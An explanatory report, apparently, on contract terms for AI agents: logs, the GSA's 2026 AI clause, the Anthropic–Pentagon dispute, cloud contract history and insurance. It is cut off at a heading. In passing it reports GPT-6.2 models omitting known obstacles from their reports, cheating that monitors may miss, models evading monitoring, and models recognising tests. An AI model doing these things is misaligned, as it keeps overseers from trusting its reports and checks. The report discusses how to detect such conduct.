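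Shared logs are the best evidence of whether the customer and the agent both contributed to a failure, provided they record the customer's instructions, settings and approvals as well as the agent's actions. The customer should receive its copy as the agent works, so that neither side can alter the record unnoticed. The agent's own reports are no substitute for logs because they can be incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models omitted known obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

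Logs add to the data that a thief could steal, and somebody has to read them. Software can do much of the reading, but UK AISI warns that its automated monitor may miss cases of cheating, so it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A customer that relied on such a monitor could understate its claim by missing some breaches.

With an independent tester, neither side has to trust the other's figures, and a fault may be fixed before release. When SecureBio reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. The work took 18 days from first access to final report. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and cited the short time as one reason its results were weak evidence.

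Answering some questions also requires more access than a vendor will readily give. METR (2026) says that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether its models are merely getting better at evading monitoring. A furniture maker couldn't afford an investigation like that alone, but a trade association could pay for one test of an agent that many of its members use.

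Under a reversed burden of proof, once the customer shows that the agent made a bad payment, the vendor must prove that the customer caused it. If the evidence is unclear, the vendor loses. This is reasonable when the vendor holds the records and understands the model. Mayer Brown recommends a similar approach to missed targets in integration deals. But the vendor will sometimes pay for the customer's mistakes, and it will probably charge more or ask for a lower liability cap in return. It will also need the customer's records, such as who changed the approved list and when. The furniture maker's strong clause excuses the vendor if the customer had switched off the account check, but does not specify who must prove this, so the furniture maker should add a sentence placing that burden on the vendor.

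## What can a government obtain as a buyer?

Unlike the furniture maker, which has to negotiate each term, the US government can write its own clause and require vendors to accept it before they sell to federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, did this for AI in 2026. Its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19 after two drafts.

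Much of GSA's bargaining power comes from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with prices and terms agreed in advance. GSA can change these contracts at once by sending every vendor the same modification. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that GSA rarely grants exceptions and can decline to extend the contract of a vendor that refuses. A vendor that rejects the AI clause therefore risks losing all its sales through the schedule, including sales of products without AI.

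GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation," a departure from its own purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, requires GSA's purchasing staff to use such a clause in new solicitations from its effective date and allows them to add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking comes later, with another round of public comment, so GSA could still change the wording.

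### From the March draft to the final text

GSA released the first draft on March 6, 2026, and the second in June. The table compares both drafts with the final text, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* and the reporter K. Sophie Will describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
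|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless incidental to the purchase or part of a common commercial product | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Neutral or factual answers | Vendor makes "commercial efforts to ensure" that the system follows the Unbiased AI Principles | Vendor ensures that it does | Vendor makes reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
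| Suppliers | Vendor answers for its service providers' compliance | Separate duties for four kinds of company in the supply chain | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Government may suspend use over performance issues | Government may suspend use until the vendor resolves performance issues | Government may suspend use at any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Vendor pays | Vendor pays, up to a cap | Vendor pays, up to 25% of the affected order |

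The promise about neutral answers changed the most. It began with President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must not favor what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI." In a later memorandum, M-26-04, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles.

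The March draft required only an effort. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the June draft dropped that qualifier, which turned the duty into a promise of a result. A single slanted answer could then have been a breach, and officials would have had a strong say in what counted as slanted. The final text returns to reasonable efforts and drops the list of principles.

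Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah." She says in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the revisions show how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. The government probably lost little by dropping it. No vendor could have kept a promise of perfect neutrality, so the requirement would mainly have let officials claim a breach whenever they wanted.

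Some of that risk remains because vendors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people will disagree about what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts.

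Some changes between drafts also favored the government. It no longer has to cite a performance problem before suspending a system, and the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, had asked for a phased introduction (PSC 2026). GSA published the final text on September 28, three weeks before it took effect.

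### Who answers for a rented model

Most of the industry's objections concerned models that a vendor sells but doesn't control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that its model supplier complied with the whole clause, although its only contract with that supplier was a click-through agreement. The invoice agent's vendor would be in the same position if it sold to a federal agency.

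Companies disagreed about who should be responsible instead. Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software trade association, wanted the clause limited to the developers of language models, with an exception for companies that build custom systems for the government. Nvidia, which publishes models that anyone can download, argued nearly the opposite, that the duties should fall on whoever receives government data, because a model's publisher may never receive any. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) collects both positions.

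Each company proposed a rule that would leave most of the work to others, but each had a reasonable argument. Palantir can't retrain a model it rents, and Nvidia can't protect invoices it never sees. Who should be responsible depends on what is being promised. Whoever stores the invoices is best placed to protect them, while the developer knows most about why a model invents facts.

GSA mostly adopted Nvidia's test. The vendor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data and that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI. If the invoice agent's vendor sends each invoice to a model company's servers, the clause covers that company. It generally doesn't cover the publisher of a model that the vendor downloads and runs on its own servers. Vendors also need not pass on the requirements about foreign ownership or control for fully open models. A model qualifies only if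 its developer has published the code and training data as well as the weights.

Palantir's side got softer wording. A vendor must use best efforts when it checks and oversees its subcontractors. Will presents this as stricter than the June draft, which required "due diligence," but the difference may be small, since both are promises of care. To show that it has complied, the vendor provides written attestations from its subcontractors and records of its own checks. Those documents would show that the vendor asked its model company about invented facts, but not how often the model invents them.

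A small vendor that uses a model under click-through terms will struggle to pass the clause on to the model company, though this may become easier once the large model companies have accepted GSA's terms in their own federal contracts.

### What the vendor must report

A vendor has seven calendar days to tell the government about certain changes for the worse, including any material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, makes output materially more biased, or makes the system less truthful or less capable. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any harm the vendor found.

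The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the government may learn of it long after it happens. Suppose a federal agency uses the invoice agent, and the vendor installs a new model on October 1. On October 20 the vendor discovers that the new model approves more invoices with altered bank details. It then has until October 27 to tell the agency, which by then will have relied on a weaker check for almost four weeks. The furniture maker's strong clause would have required 30 days' notice and a trial run before the change.

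The rule also gives vendors an incentive to test less, because a vendor that tests each release carefully will find more problems to report than one that barely tests.

When a vendor retires or replaces a model, the final clause requires the vendor to use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor while the old model still runs, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This period doesn't give the government advance notice of every change, but an agency could use it to run the same invoices through both models.

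If a model company retires a model that the vendor rents, the vendor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on November 30. A vendor that waited the full five business days would have told its agency on October 7, leaving 54 days to test the replacement. If a model company gave shorter notice, the agency could have very little time even if the vendor complied with the contract.

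Vendors must also report their own material violations of the clause within 72 hours. The March draft had set the same deadline for reporting incidents, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A duty to report violations is valuable because the vendor usually holds the evidence. If it discovers that a subcontractor trained a model on an agency's invoices in breach of the clause, it must report the breach even if nobody else has noticed. The duty relies on the vendor's honesty, but concealing a known violation would get it into far more trouble than the violation itself might have.

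### What the government can do without proving a breach

Private customers struggle to prove that an AI system broke a promise about average behavior. GSA's clause partly avoids the problem, because the government can test a system and stop using it without first proving anything.

The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. It may test the system as its own staff use it, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This is better than testing a demonstration copy, which may have different settings, instructions or safeguards. A model could still recognize a test, though an agency could make that harder by mixing test invoices with real ones. The agency would also need a test set, which several small agencies could share.

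An agency with the right to suspend use "at any time" can do so without arguing about whether nine errors in 500 amount to a breach. Federal agencies can generally already end a contract for their own convenience, so the new right mainly lets them act faster and keep the contract in place while the vendor fixes the fault. It is most useful to an agency that can do without the system for a while. If no one on staff still knows how to pay invoices, suspending the agent that pays them may do more harm than leaving it on.

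For agents, the clause requires a summary of the steps the system recorded, the sources it retrieved, how it chose between models, and which human reviewers had access. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning." The duty covers only what the system records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the vendor may use its best efforts to build it and offer a substitute in the meantime. GSA seems to have accepted that some vendors can't yet produce the logs it wants.

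The clause prevails over a vendor's terms of service when the two conflict, so a vendor can't cancel the seven-day notice by posting new terms online. But an "as is" disclaimer conflicts with the clause only if it disclaims something the clause requires. The clause requires reasonable efforts and sets no error rate, so a vendor could probably still disclaim any promise that each answer is correct.

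The clause gives the government less help in recovering money. If the government ends an order for cause, the vendor may have to pay the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25 percent of the order's value. On a $200,000 order, that is at most $50,000. This provision covers decommissioning costs, so the agency would have to rely on the rest of its contract to determine who bears a $400,000 payment to a fraudster.

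### Whether private buyers have copied the clause

Zava, a blogger, urges companies to borrow the successor access, the seven-day notice and the right to test a live system, but this advice does not show that any company has done so. The clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, and many companies negotiate new terms only when a subscription comes up for renewal.

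There is better evidence that GSA's terms are spreading among governments. In September 2026 GSA expanded a deal that gives governments a 50 percent discount on usage of OpenAI's models. According to GSA, the agreement incorporates its AI terms and is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies. A town council could therefore get terms it could not have negotiated alone. The deal predates the final clause's effective date, so its terms may not match the final text.

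Private customers might also benefit without asking if vendors give all their customers the testing tools and step summaries they build for agencies. That is less likely if a vendor runs a separate version of its product for the government.

### When the vendor limits the customer

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was a vendor trying to restrict its customer. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful purposes" and set a deadline. Anthropic still refused, and in late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the break as the background to GSA's first draft of the AI clause.

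The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also said it didn't want to do the things Anthropic feared. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons, and that surveillance law didn't yet account for what AI can infer from data the government may lawfully buy. The Pentagon's position is stronger when the law already sets a clear limit, because a contract term then adds little, and weaker for uses the law has not yet addressed, where "lawful" may include nearly everything.

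GSA's March draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use covered AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and made the clause prevail over the vendor's terms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that a vendor's own limits on lawful government use would probably have had no effect. GSA narrowed the license in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains, and the Professional Services Council welcomed the change. A vendor's usage policy is now more likely to remain in force, since the clause overrides only terms that conflict with it.

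The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

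Relations with the civilian side of the government have since recovered. On October 28, 2026, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that GSA had expanded its own deal for Claude, with a 40 percent discount on usage. That deal doesn't show that the Pentagon has accepted Anthropic's limits or resumed buying from it.

A company that dislikes a vendor's usage policy can buy from a competitor. The government could also direct every other agency to stop using the vendor, and it could threaten the vendor's business with defense contractors. Anthropic kept its restrictions at the risk of losing far more than one contract. A smaller vendor, or one that depended on federal sales, might have given in.

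### The Pentagon's own templates

On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance on how its staff should apply the Unbiased AI Principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that staff must follow the White House's directives but can adapt the wording to each purchase and its level of risk. The guidance comes with three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose what the vendor must disclose. The second lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides language for the contract.

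Much of what a government can obtain as a buyer is information. The Pentagon must learn enough from a vendor to judge whether a model follows the principles, and the guidance allows for resellers knowing less than the model's developer. This is realistic, but it means the Pentagon may learn least about a model when it buys through a long chain of suppliers. The White House asked for documents about a model's training and testing mainly to police political bias, but they could also help an agency assess the model's safety.

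### The European Union's model clauses

European public bodies can use a voluntary set of model clauses for buying AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission first published the clauses in 2023, building on terms that Amsterdam had written for algorithms. An update in March 2025 has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. An agent that pays invoices would probably fall under the lighter version.

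The high-risk version turns many of the AI Act's duties into promises to the customer. The vendor must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and security. Most of these promises concern the vendor's processes. A city that buys a system for screening benefit claims could enforce them itself, without waiting for a regulator. The clauses leave payment, intellectual property and liability to the main contract, so the city still has to negotiate who pays when the system wrongly cuts off a family's benefits.

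GSA's clause is narrower in some ways, because it applies only to language models and covers vendors' risk management in less detail. But GSA's staff have to use it, while a European city can ignore the model clauses or drop any that a vendor dislikes. A template is therefore weak evidence of what public bodies sign. A vendor may also give up the sale if a small city insists on the full version. Refusing to sell is a weaker threat against GSA, which can withhold the vendor's whole federal schedule contract.

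## How did cloud security contracts develop, and did they improve security?

GSA could write one clause and require every vendor to accept it, but most companies that began renting cloud services in the late 2000s lacked that power and accepted whatever terms the vendor posted. (A cloud service is storage, computing power or software that runs on the vendor's machines and that customers use over the internet.) Some of those terms improved over the next fifteen years. AI vendors use much the same kind of contract, so this history is probably the best guide to how promises about AI will develop.

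### What vendors promised in 2010

*The Terms They Are A-Changin'* (Bradshaw, Millard and Walden, 2011) is the most detailed early study. It examined 31 sets of standard terms from 27 providers in January 2010 and checked them again that summer. Customers could accept all the terms online, so the sample leaves out negotiated deals. The study comes from the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. Microsoft funds the project, which describes itself as academically independent.

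Most of the vendors accepted very little responsibility. Amazon's agreement made customers solely responsible for securing and backing up their data and denied liability for any unauthorized access or loss, so a company that stored its backups with Amazon needed another copy elsewhere.

Some vendors promised uptime, but the remedy was always a credit toward future bills, so customers who left got nothing. The credit usually had a ceiling, such as one month's fees. ElasticHosts, a small hosting company, promised 100 percent uptime but did not count announced maintenance, failures by its own suppliers or attacks by outsiders. All the US vendors in the sample refused to pay for damage from using their services, especially indirect losses such as missed sales. Vendors that capped their liability typically limited it to one month's fees.

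Many vendors could also change the contract by posting a new version online. Only about half of the documents had a revision date, so a customer might have had to compare two long texts line by line to see whether anything had changed.

Cloud vendors were often more careful than these weak promises required. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that vendors usually kept several copies of each file, so a hardware failure was much less likely to destroy data in the cloud than on a customer's own machines. Stronger contracts in later years therefore don't show, by themselves, that vendors became more careful.

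### What customers gained

Large customers began to push back. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012) drew on interviews with vendors, customers and others in the market. It found that the two sides negotiated most over liability, service levels, data protection and security, termination, intellectual property, and the vendor's right to change the service. Customers' biggest complaint was generally that vendors would not pay for outages and lost data. Vendors replied that customers wanted both the lowest prices and the strongest guarantees.

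Hon and colleagues expected ordinary customers to get better terms as vendors reused concessions from large deals and regulators acted on consumer contracts. Two years later, Maughan, Ford and Stevenson reported in *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2014) that vendors had become more flexible over the previous 18 months.

Uptime was the easiest subject to agree on because outages are visible and embarrassing, and both sides can measure them. A promise of 99.9 percent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Hunton's *Strategies for Evaluating Cloud Computing Agreements* describes how a multi-day failure at Amazon in April 2011 affected hundreds of businesses and drew attention to contract terms. But when a provider missed its uptime target, the remedy was usually still a service credit.

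Vendors also began to promise notice of security breaches, often within one to three days. Customers needed this notice because many laws require them to tell people whose data was stolen. Vendors offered audit reports such as SOC 2 as assurance before any breach, because they could not let thousands of customers inspect their data centers.

Some customers also won what lawyers call a supercap, a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches. A contract might limit most claims to one year's fees but allow up to five times that amount for a data breach.

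In *Contracts for Clouds, Revisited*, Queen Mary researchers Michels, Millard and Turton (2021) compared the standard contracts for 40 major cloud services with surveys from 2010, 2013 and 2015. They found changes in warranty and liability terms, but they mainly concluded that contracts had become better suited to each customer's location and closer to European consumer law. This suggests that legislation did at least as much as bargaining to change the terms most customers sign.

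### Who had which duty at Snowflake

Cloud vendors divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared-responsibility model. The vendor secures the service itself, and the customer secures its own use of it, including who has an account, what each person can open and how they log in. This division makes sense because a vendor can't know when a customer's employee quits.

Thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes other companies' data, show where the model falls short. In the spring of 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of Snowflake customers, including AT&T and Ticketmaster, and copied their data. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts, warned roughly 165 customers that they might be affected. Malicious software on the computers of customers' employees and contractors had collected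 many of the passwords, in some cases years earlier.

| Task | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Snowflake's own systems | Snowflake | Mandiant found no sign of a break-in |
| Offer a second login check, such as a code on a phone | Snowflake | It did, but users had to turn it on for themselves |
| Use the second check | Customer | The accounts that thieves entered did not |
| Replace stolen passwords | Customer | Some still worked years after the theft |
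| Choose what a new account requires by default | Snowflake | A password alone was enough |

Under the shared-responsibility model, most of the blame falls on the customers. But the last row matters most, because one decision by Snowflake about its default settings could protect thousands of customers at once. In July 2024 Snowflake gave administrators a way to require the second check for all their users. From October it required the check by default for people who use passwords in new accounts, and in December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins.

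These changes were more likely a response to bad publicity, lawsuits and worried customers than to the contracts, which left login security largely to the customer. A customer could still use a contract to get such a change before a theft. For the invoice agent, the furniture maker might ask that every new account start with a low payment limit that customers must deliberately raise. If the agent starts with no limit and the contract only tells customers to set one, some customers won't do it.

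### Terms that the law makes customers obtain

The European Union gave small customers contract terms they could not have negotiated by requiring them to have those terms. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company that lets a vendor handle personal data on its behalf must have a contract in which the vendor promises to follow the customer's documented instructions, keep the data secure, help the customer deal with breaches, allow audits, and delete or return the data at the end. Regulators can fine either side up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

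Since every customer subject to the GDPR needs these terms, vendors publish them ready-made. A European furniture maker gets much the same data processing agreement as a bank, without asking for it. Article 28 also requires the vendor to impose the same data protection duties on any company it hires to process the data, and the vendor remains liable to the customer if that company fails to meet them. By contrast, Vandenbergh found that environmental requirements seldom got past the first tier of suppliers.

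But Article 28 covers only personal data, and it requires only security "appropriate" to the risk. It sets no minimum for what the vendor must pay after a breach. It also does little to help if the invoice agent keeps suppliers' bank details secure but pays a fraudster.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to covering behavior. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to have contracts with their technology vendors that describe the service, specify where the vendor processes data, and oblige the vendor to help with incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the vendor, and a transition period so that the customer can leave safely.

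A bank that relied on an AI agent for a critical function would therefore need performance targets in its contract. But Article 30 doesn't specify which aspects of performance to measure, so the bank and its vendor might set targets for uptime and response time but none for wrong payments. Regulators could close that gap with guidance on AI services.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) considers this route for AI agents. Microsoft funded the paper, which was published in July and comes from the same Queen Mary project. Its example is a British rule for financial companies that outsource technology. These companies must make sure that the vendor discloses any development that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the customer, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Vendors responded by offering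 special terms for financial customers.

Reed and colleagues expect AI vendors to resist more than cloud vendors did, because the main risk is an unwanted action that nobody can predict. They also doubt that customers can get everything they need by contract, because vendors keep much of their knowledge confidential and a customer has to know what to ask for. They therefore suggest that regulators could publish a list of the information customers should obtain from their suppliers. A vendor could lawfully refuse, but refusal would be harder to justify if every customer made the same request.

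Some of this is already happening under the EU's AI Act. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how European customers pass the Act's demands to suppliers abroad through questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses and duties to report incidents. A Kenyan software company may have to provide evidence of its testing to keep a German customer, even if the Act doesn't apply to the company directly. The study relies on documents and imagined business scenarios, so it explains how this pressure works but not how many companies it affects.

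### What customers get today

Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) shows what terms companies sign when they buy ordinary online software. Common Paper sells contract software and publishes the template behind these agreements, so it benefits if companies treat that template as the norm. The report covers 16,140 signed agreements sent by 2,223 companies, including confidentiality agreements and early-access deals. The percentages below are for subscription contracts only, and "2026" means the year that ended in June.

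| Term | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cap equal to half the fees | 7% (2024) | 2.5% |
| Higher cap for at least one kind of claim | 4.1% (2025) | 6.9% |
| Higher cap for privacy and security breaches | 4.6% (2024) | 3.8% |
| No cap for at least one kind of claim | 1.1% (2025) | 10.2% |
| Service level agreement | 29% (2024) | 26% |
| Security policy | 37% (2024) | 34% |

In 96 percent of the contracts, the main liability cap equals the fees paid, usually for one year. On a contract worth $60,000 a year, a customer could recover up to $60,000, compared with about $5,000 under the one-month caps that were typical in 2010. The two samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but it seems clear that caps have risen.

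The supercap for data breaches, which lawyers often present as a standard request, appears in fewer than 4% of the contracts. Uptime promises and security policies are each missing from most of the contracts, and they have become slightly less common since 2024. About nine in ten of the security policies require only reasonable efforts. Common Paper's template probably attracts smaller companies, and large customers are likely to get better terms, but the strongest cloud terms remain rare for ordinary customers after fifteen years of negotiation.

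Part of the sharp rise in unlimited claims may be due to the new version of Common Paper's template, released in 2025, because a change in a form's layout can alter what people fill in. The unlimited claims mostly concern extreme conduct such as gross negligence, willful misconduct and fraud.

A higher cap for data breaches would not help the furniture maker with its forged invoice. Because no data leaked, the payment would fall under the main cap, or the vendor's promises would not cover it. The customer would have to add a new category, such as payments outside the agent's authority, as the furniture maker's strong clause does. Vendors seem to be moving the other way. Common Paper reports that some now add terms that make customers solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

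### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

A liability cap matters most when a loss is many times larger than the fees. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. According to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to reject the case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars." Even $9 million would be less than 2 percent of what Delta says it lost.

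Delta sued CrowdStrike for breach of contract in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It also made claims that might get around the cap, including gross negligence, which means failing to take even slight care. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike skipped routine quality checks and sent the update to everyone at once instead of in stages. Delta also alleges that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault.

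In May 2025 the judge let Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass proceed, along with a narrowed fraud claim. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not mean Delta has proved them. The ruling also left open whether the cap holds. CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's old computer systems and says Delta turned down its help. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its securities filings written after August 2025, describes the exchange of evidence as ongoing.

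If Delta wins on gross negligence, liability caps will protect vendors that make ordinary mistakes but not those that skip basic tests. Vendors would then have good reason to keep testing and to document their tests. If CrowdStrike wins, customers who want the same protection will have to write it into their contracts, as a growing share of Common Paper's users apparently do.

Within days of the outage, and three months before Delta sued, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when to install them. The lawsuit therefore didn't prompt these changes. CrowdStrike already had a strong reason to make them, since it could have lost many of its customers after a second outage.

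United Airlines sought to recover its CrowdStrike losses from Homesite, which had sold it cyber insurance. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports that Homesite asked a federal court in July to rule that it owes nothing. Homesite argues that payment would let United recover the same loss twice.

### Little evidence that the contracts improved security

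After two decades of cloud contracts, there is still no well-known study of whether stronger terms lead to fewer breaches. Researchers would need to compare similar vendors with stronger and weaker terms, but companies keep their contracts and many of their security failures confidential. Cloud security also improved for other reasons, including better technology and competition between a few very large vendors, so comparing security in 2010 and 2026 would provide only weak evidence about the effect of contracts.

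The closest good evidence comes from breach notification laws. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6 percent on average. Contractual notice might affect vendors less, because it can stay between the vendor and its customer, but it still lets the customer change passwords and warn people sooner.

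Some terms have a more plausible link to security than others. A yearly audit gives a vendor's engineers a deadline for removing old accounts and fixing known faults. Capping liability at one year's fees reduces what the vendor would pay for carelessness, and a service credit for downtime has no direct connection to theft. Vendors can also comply with mandatory terms on paper without improving security. Reed and colleagues argue that a regulator can easily check whether a company has completed the EU AI Act's required steps, but that completing them improves safety only if lawmakers chose the right ones. Similarly, if a contract requires a security policy but sets no standard for it, a customer can easily check that the policy exists, but the policy may not improve security.

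Vendors can also respond to liability by rewriting their contracts. In 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court removed an obstacle for insurers seeking to recover losses from a security breach at Blackbaud, which sells software to charities. Questions about liability caps and consequential losses remain open in that case. Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* suggests that vendors may react by making their systems less vulnerable, but also by limiting their liability and the right of customers' insurers to sue. Changing contracts in this way is much cheaper than improving security, but it doesn't protect anyone's data.

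Cloud contracts probably helped customers learn about security failures sooner and compare vendors more easily. There is much less reason to think the threat of damages made vendors more secure. Snowflake and CrowdStrike each made their biggest changes after a public failure, not because a customer had enforced a promise.

### What carries over to AI

Contract terms on breach notice, audit rights and who can see data carry over to AI with little change, because an AI service also runs on servers and holds customers' files. Service levels carry over less well, because wrong payments are harder to count than minutes of downtime. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should judge an AI by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. A contract could use that standard too, but the furniture maker would need to know how often its own clerks made mistakes,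 and few companies keep such records.

Duties are also harder to divide for AI agents. Snowflake's case was fairly simple because someone could list each task and name who was responsible for it, whereas an agent's mistakes often have several causes. Reed and colleagues point out that the model's developer knows its weaknesses and customers know how they will use it, but neither knows both. A contract can still make the vendor responsible for the account check and the default limits, and the customer for keeping its approved list up to date, because each clearly controls those parts. For errors with more than one cause, the parties may do better to agree in advance on how to split the loss than to argue over who caused it.

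AI failures differ from most cloud failures mainly in how many customers one fault can harm at once. CrowdStrike's update was an extreme case for ordinary software, but failures that widespread could be more typical for AI because many vendors rent the same few models. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and overlapping training data may also make the same bad decisions without any contact. A fraudster whose forged invoice fools one company's agent could send it to thousands of others.

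Vendors are reluctant to raise their caps because one fault can harm every customer at once. Suppose each customer's cap equals one year's fees and all customers pay similar fees. If 1 percent of customers suffer a loss that reaches the cap in a given year, the vendor owes about 1 percent of its annual revenue. If one faulty model causes such a loss for every customer, the vendor owes a full year's revenue. With a supercap of five times annual fees, these amounts rise to 5 percent of annual revenue and five years' revenue, and few companies could pay the larger amount. A vendor may therefore be able to pay claims up to a high cap when accidents are separate, but not in the disaster that customers fear most.

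A promise to prevent shared failures is worth more than a promise to pay for them. The furniture maker could ask its vendor to promise to release each new model to a small group of customers first and wait before releasing it to the rest. The vendor's release records would show whether it had kept that promise. But the wait has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers within minutes, but an agent that has started accepting new bank details slightly too readily might go unnoticed until customers check their accounts at the end of the month.

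## Will insurers stand behind these promises?

The invoice agent's vendor might sign the strong clause, release each new model in stages, and still be unable to pay a claim. Under the clause, the vendor promises to pay up to $500,000 if the agent pays an account that isn't on the approved list. A startup with $300,000 in the bank can't pay the full amount without insurance. If it goes bankrupt, the furniture maker has to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

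Insurance might also change how the vendor builds its agent. An insurer loses money when the agent fails, so it has a reason to demand safeguards before selling a policy. Fire safety offers a precedent. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and many state and local governments have since turned private safety codes like the association's into law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

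### Why an ordinary policy may not pay

Software vendors normally carry "errors and omissions" insurance, which covers claims that their product or service failed. The law firm Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* warns that these policies often exclude losses that AI is likely to cause, such as those from hallucinations. Many liability policies also exclude amounts the policyholder owes only because it promised more than the law requires. The strong clause is arguably such a promise, so the vendor could owe the furniture maker $400,000 for the forged invoice and get nothing from its insurer.

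Customers often ask a vendor for a certificate of insurance, a short summary of its policies. Honigman considers this insufficient because the policy behind the certificate may exclude AI errors. Being named on the vendor's policy as an additional insured has the same weakness. The furniture maker would do better to ask about the one loss it cares about:

> "Vendor will maintain at least $500,000 of insurance that covers payments the Agent makes to accounts not on the Approved List, and will show Customer the full policy, including its exclusions."

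### How an AIUC-1 certificate leads to a policy

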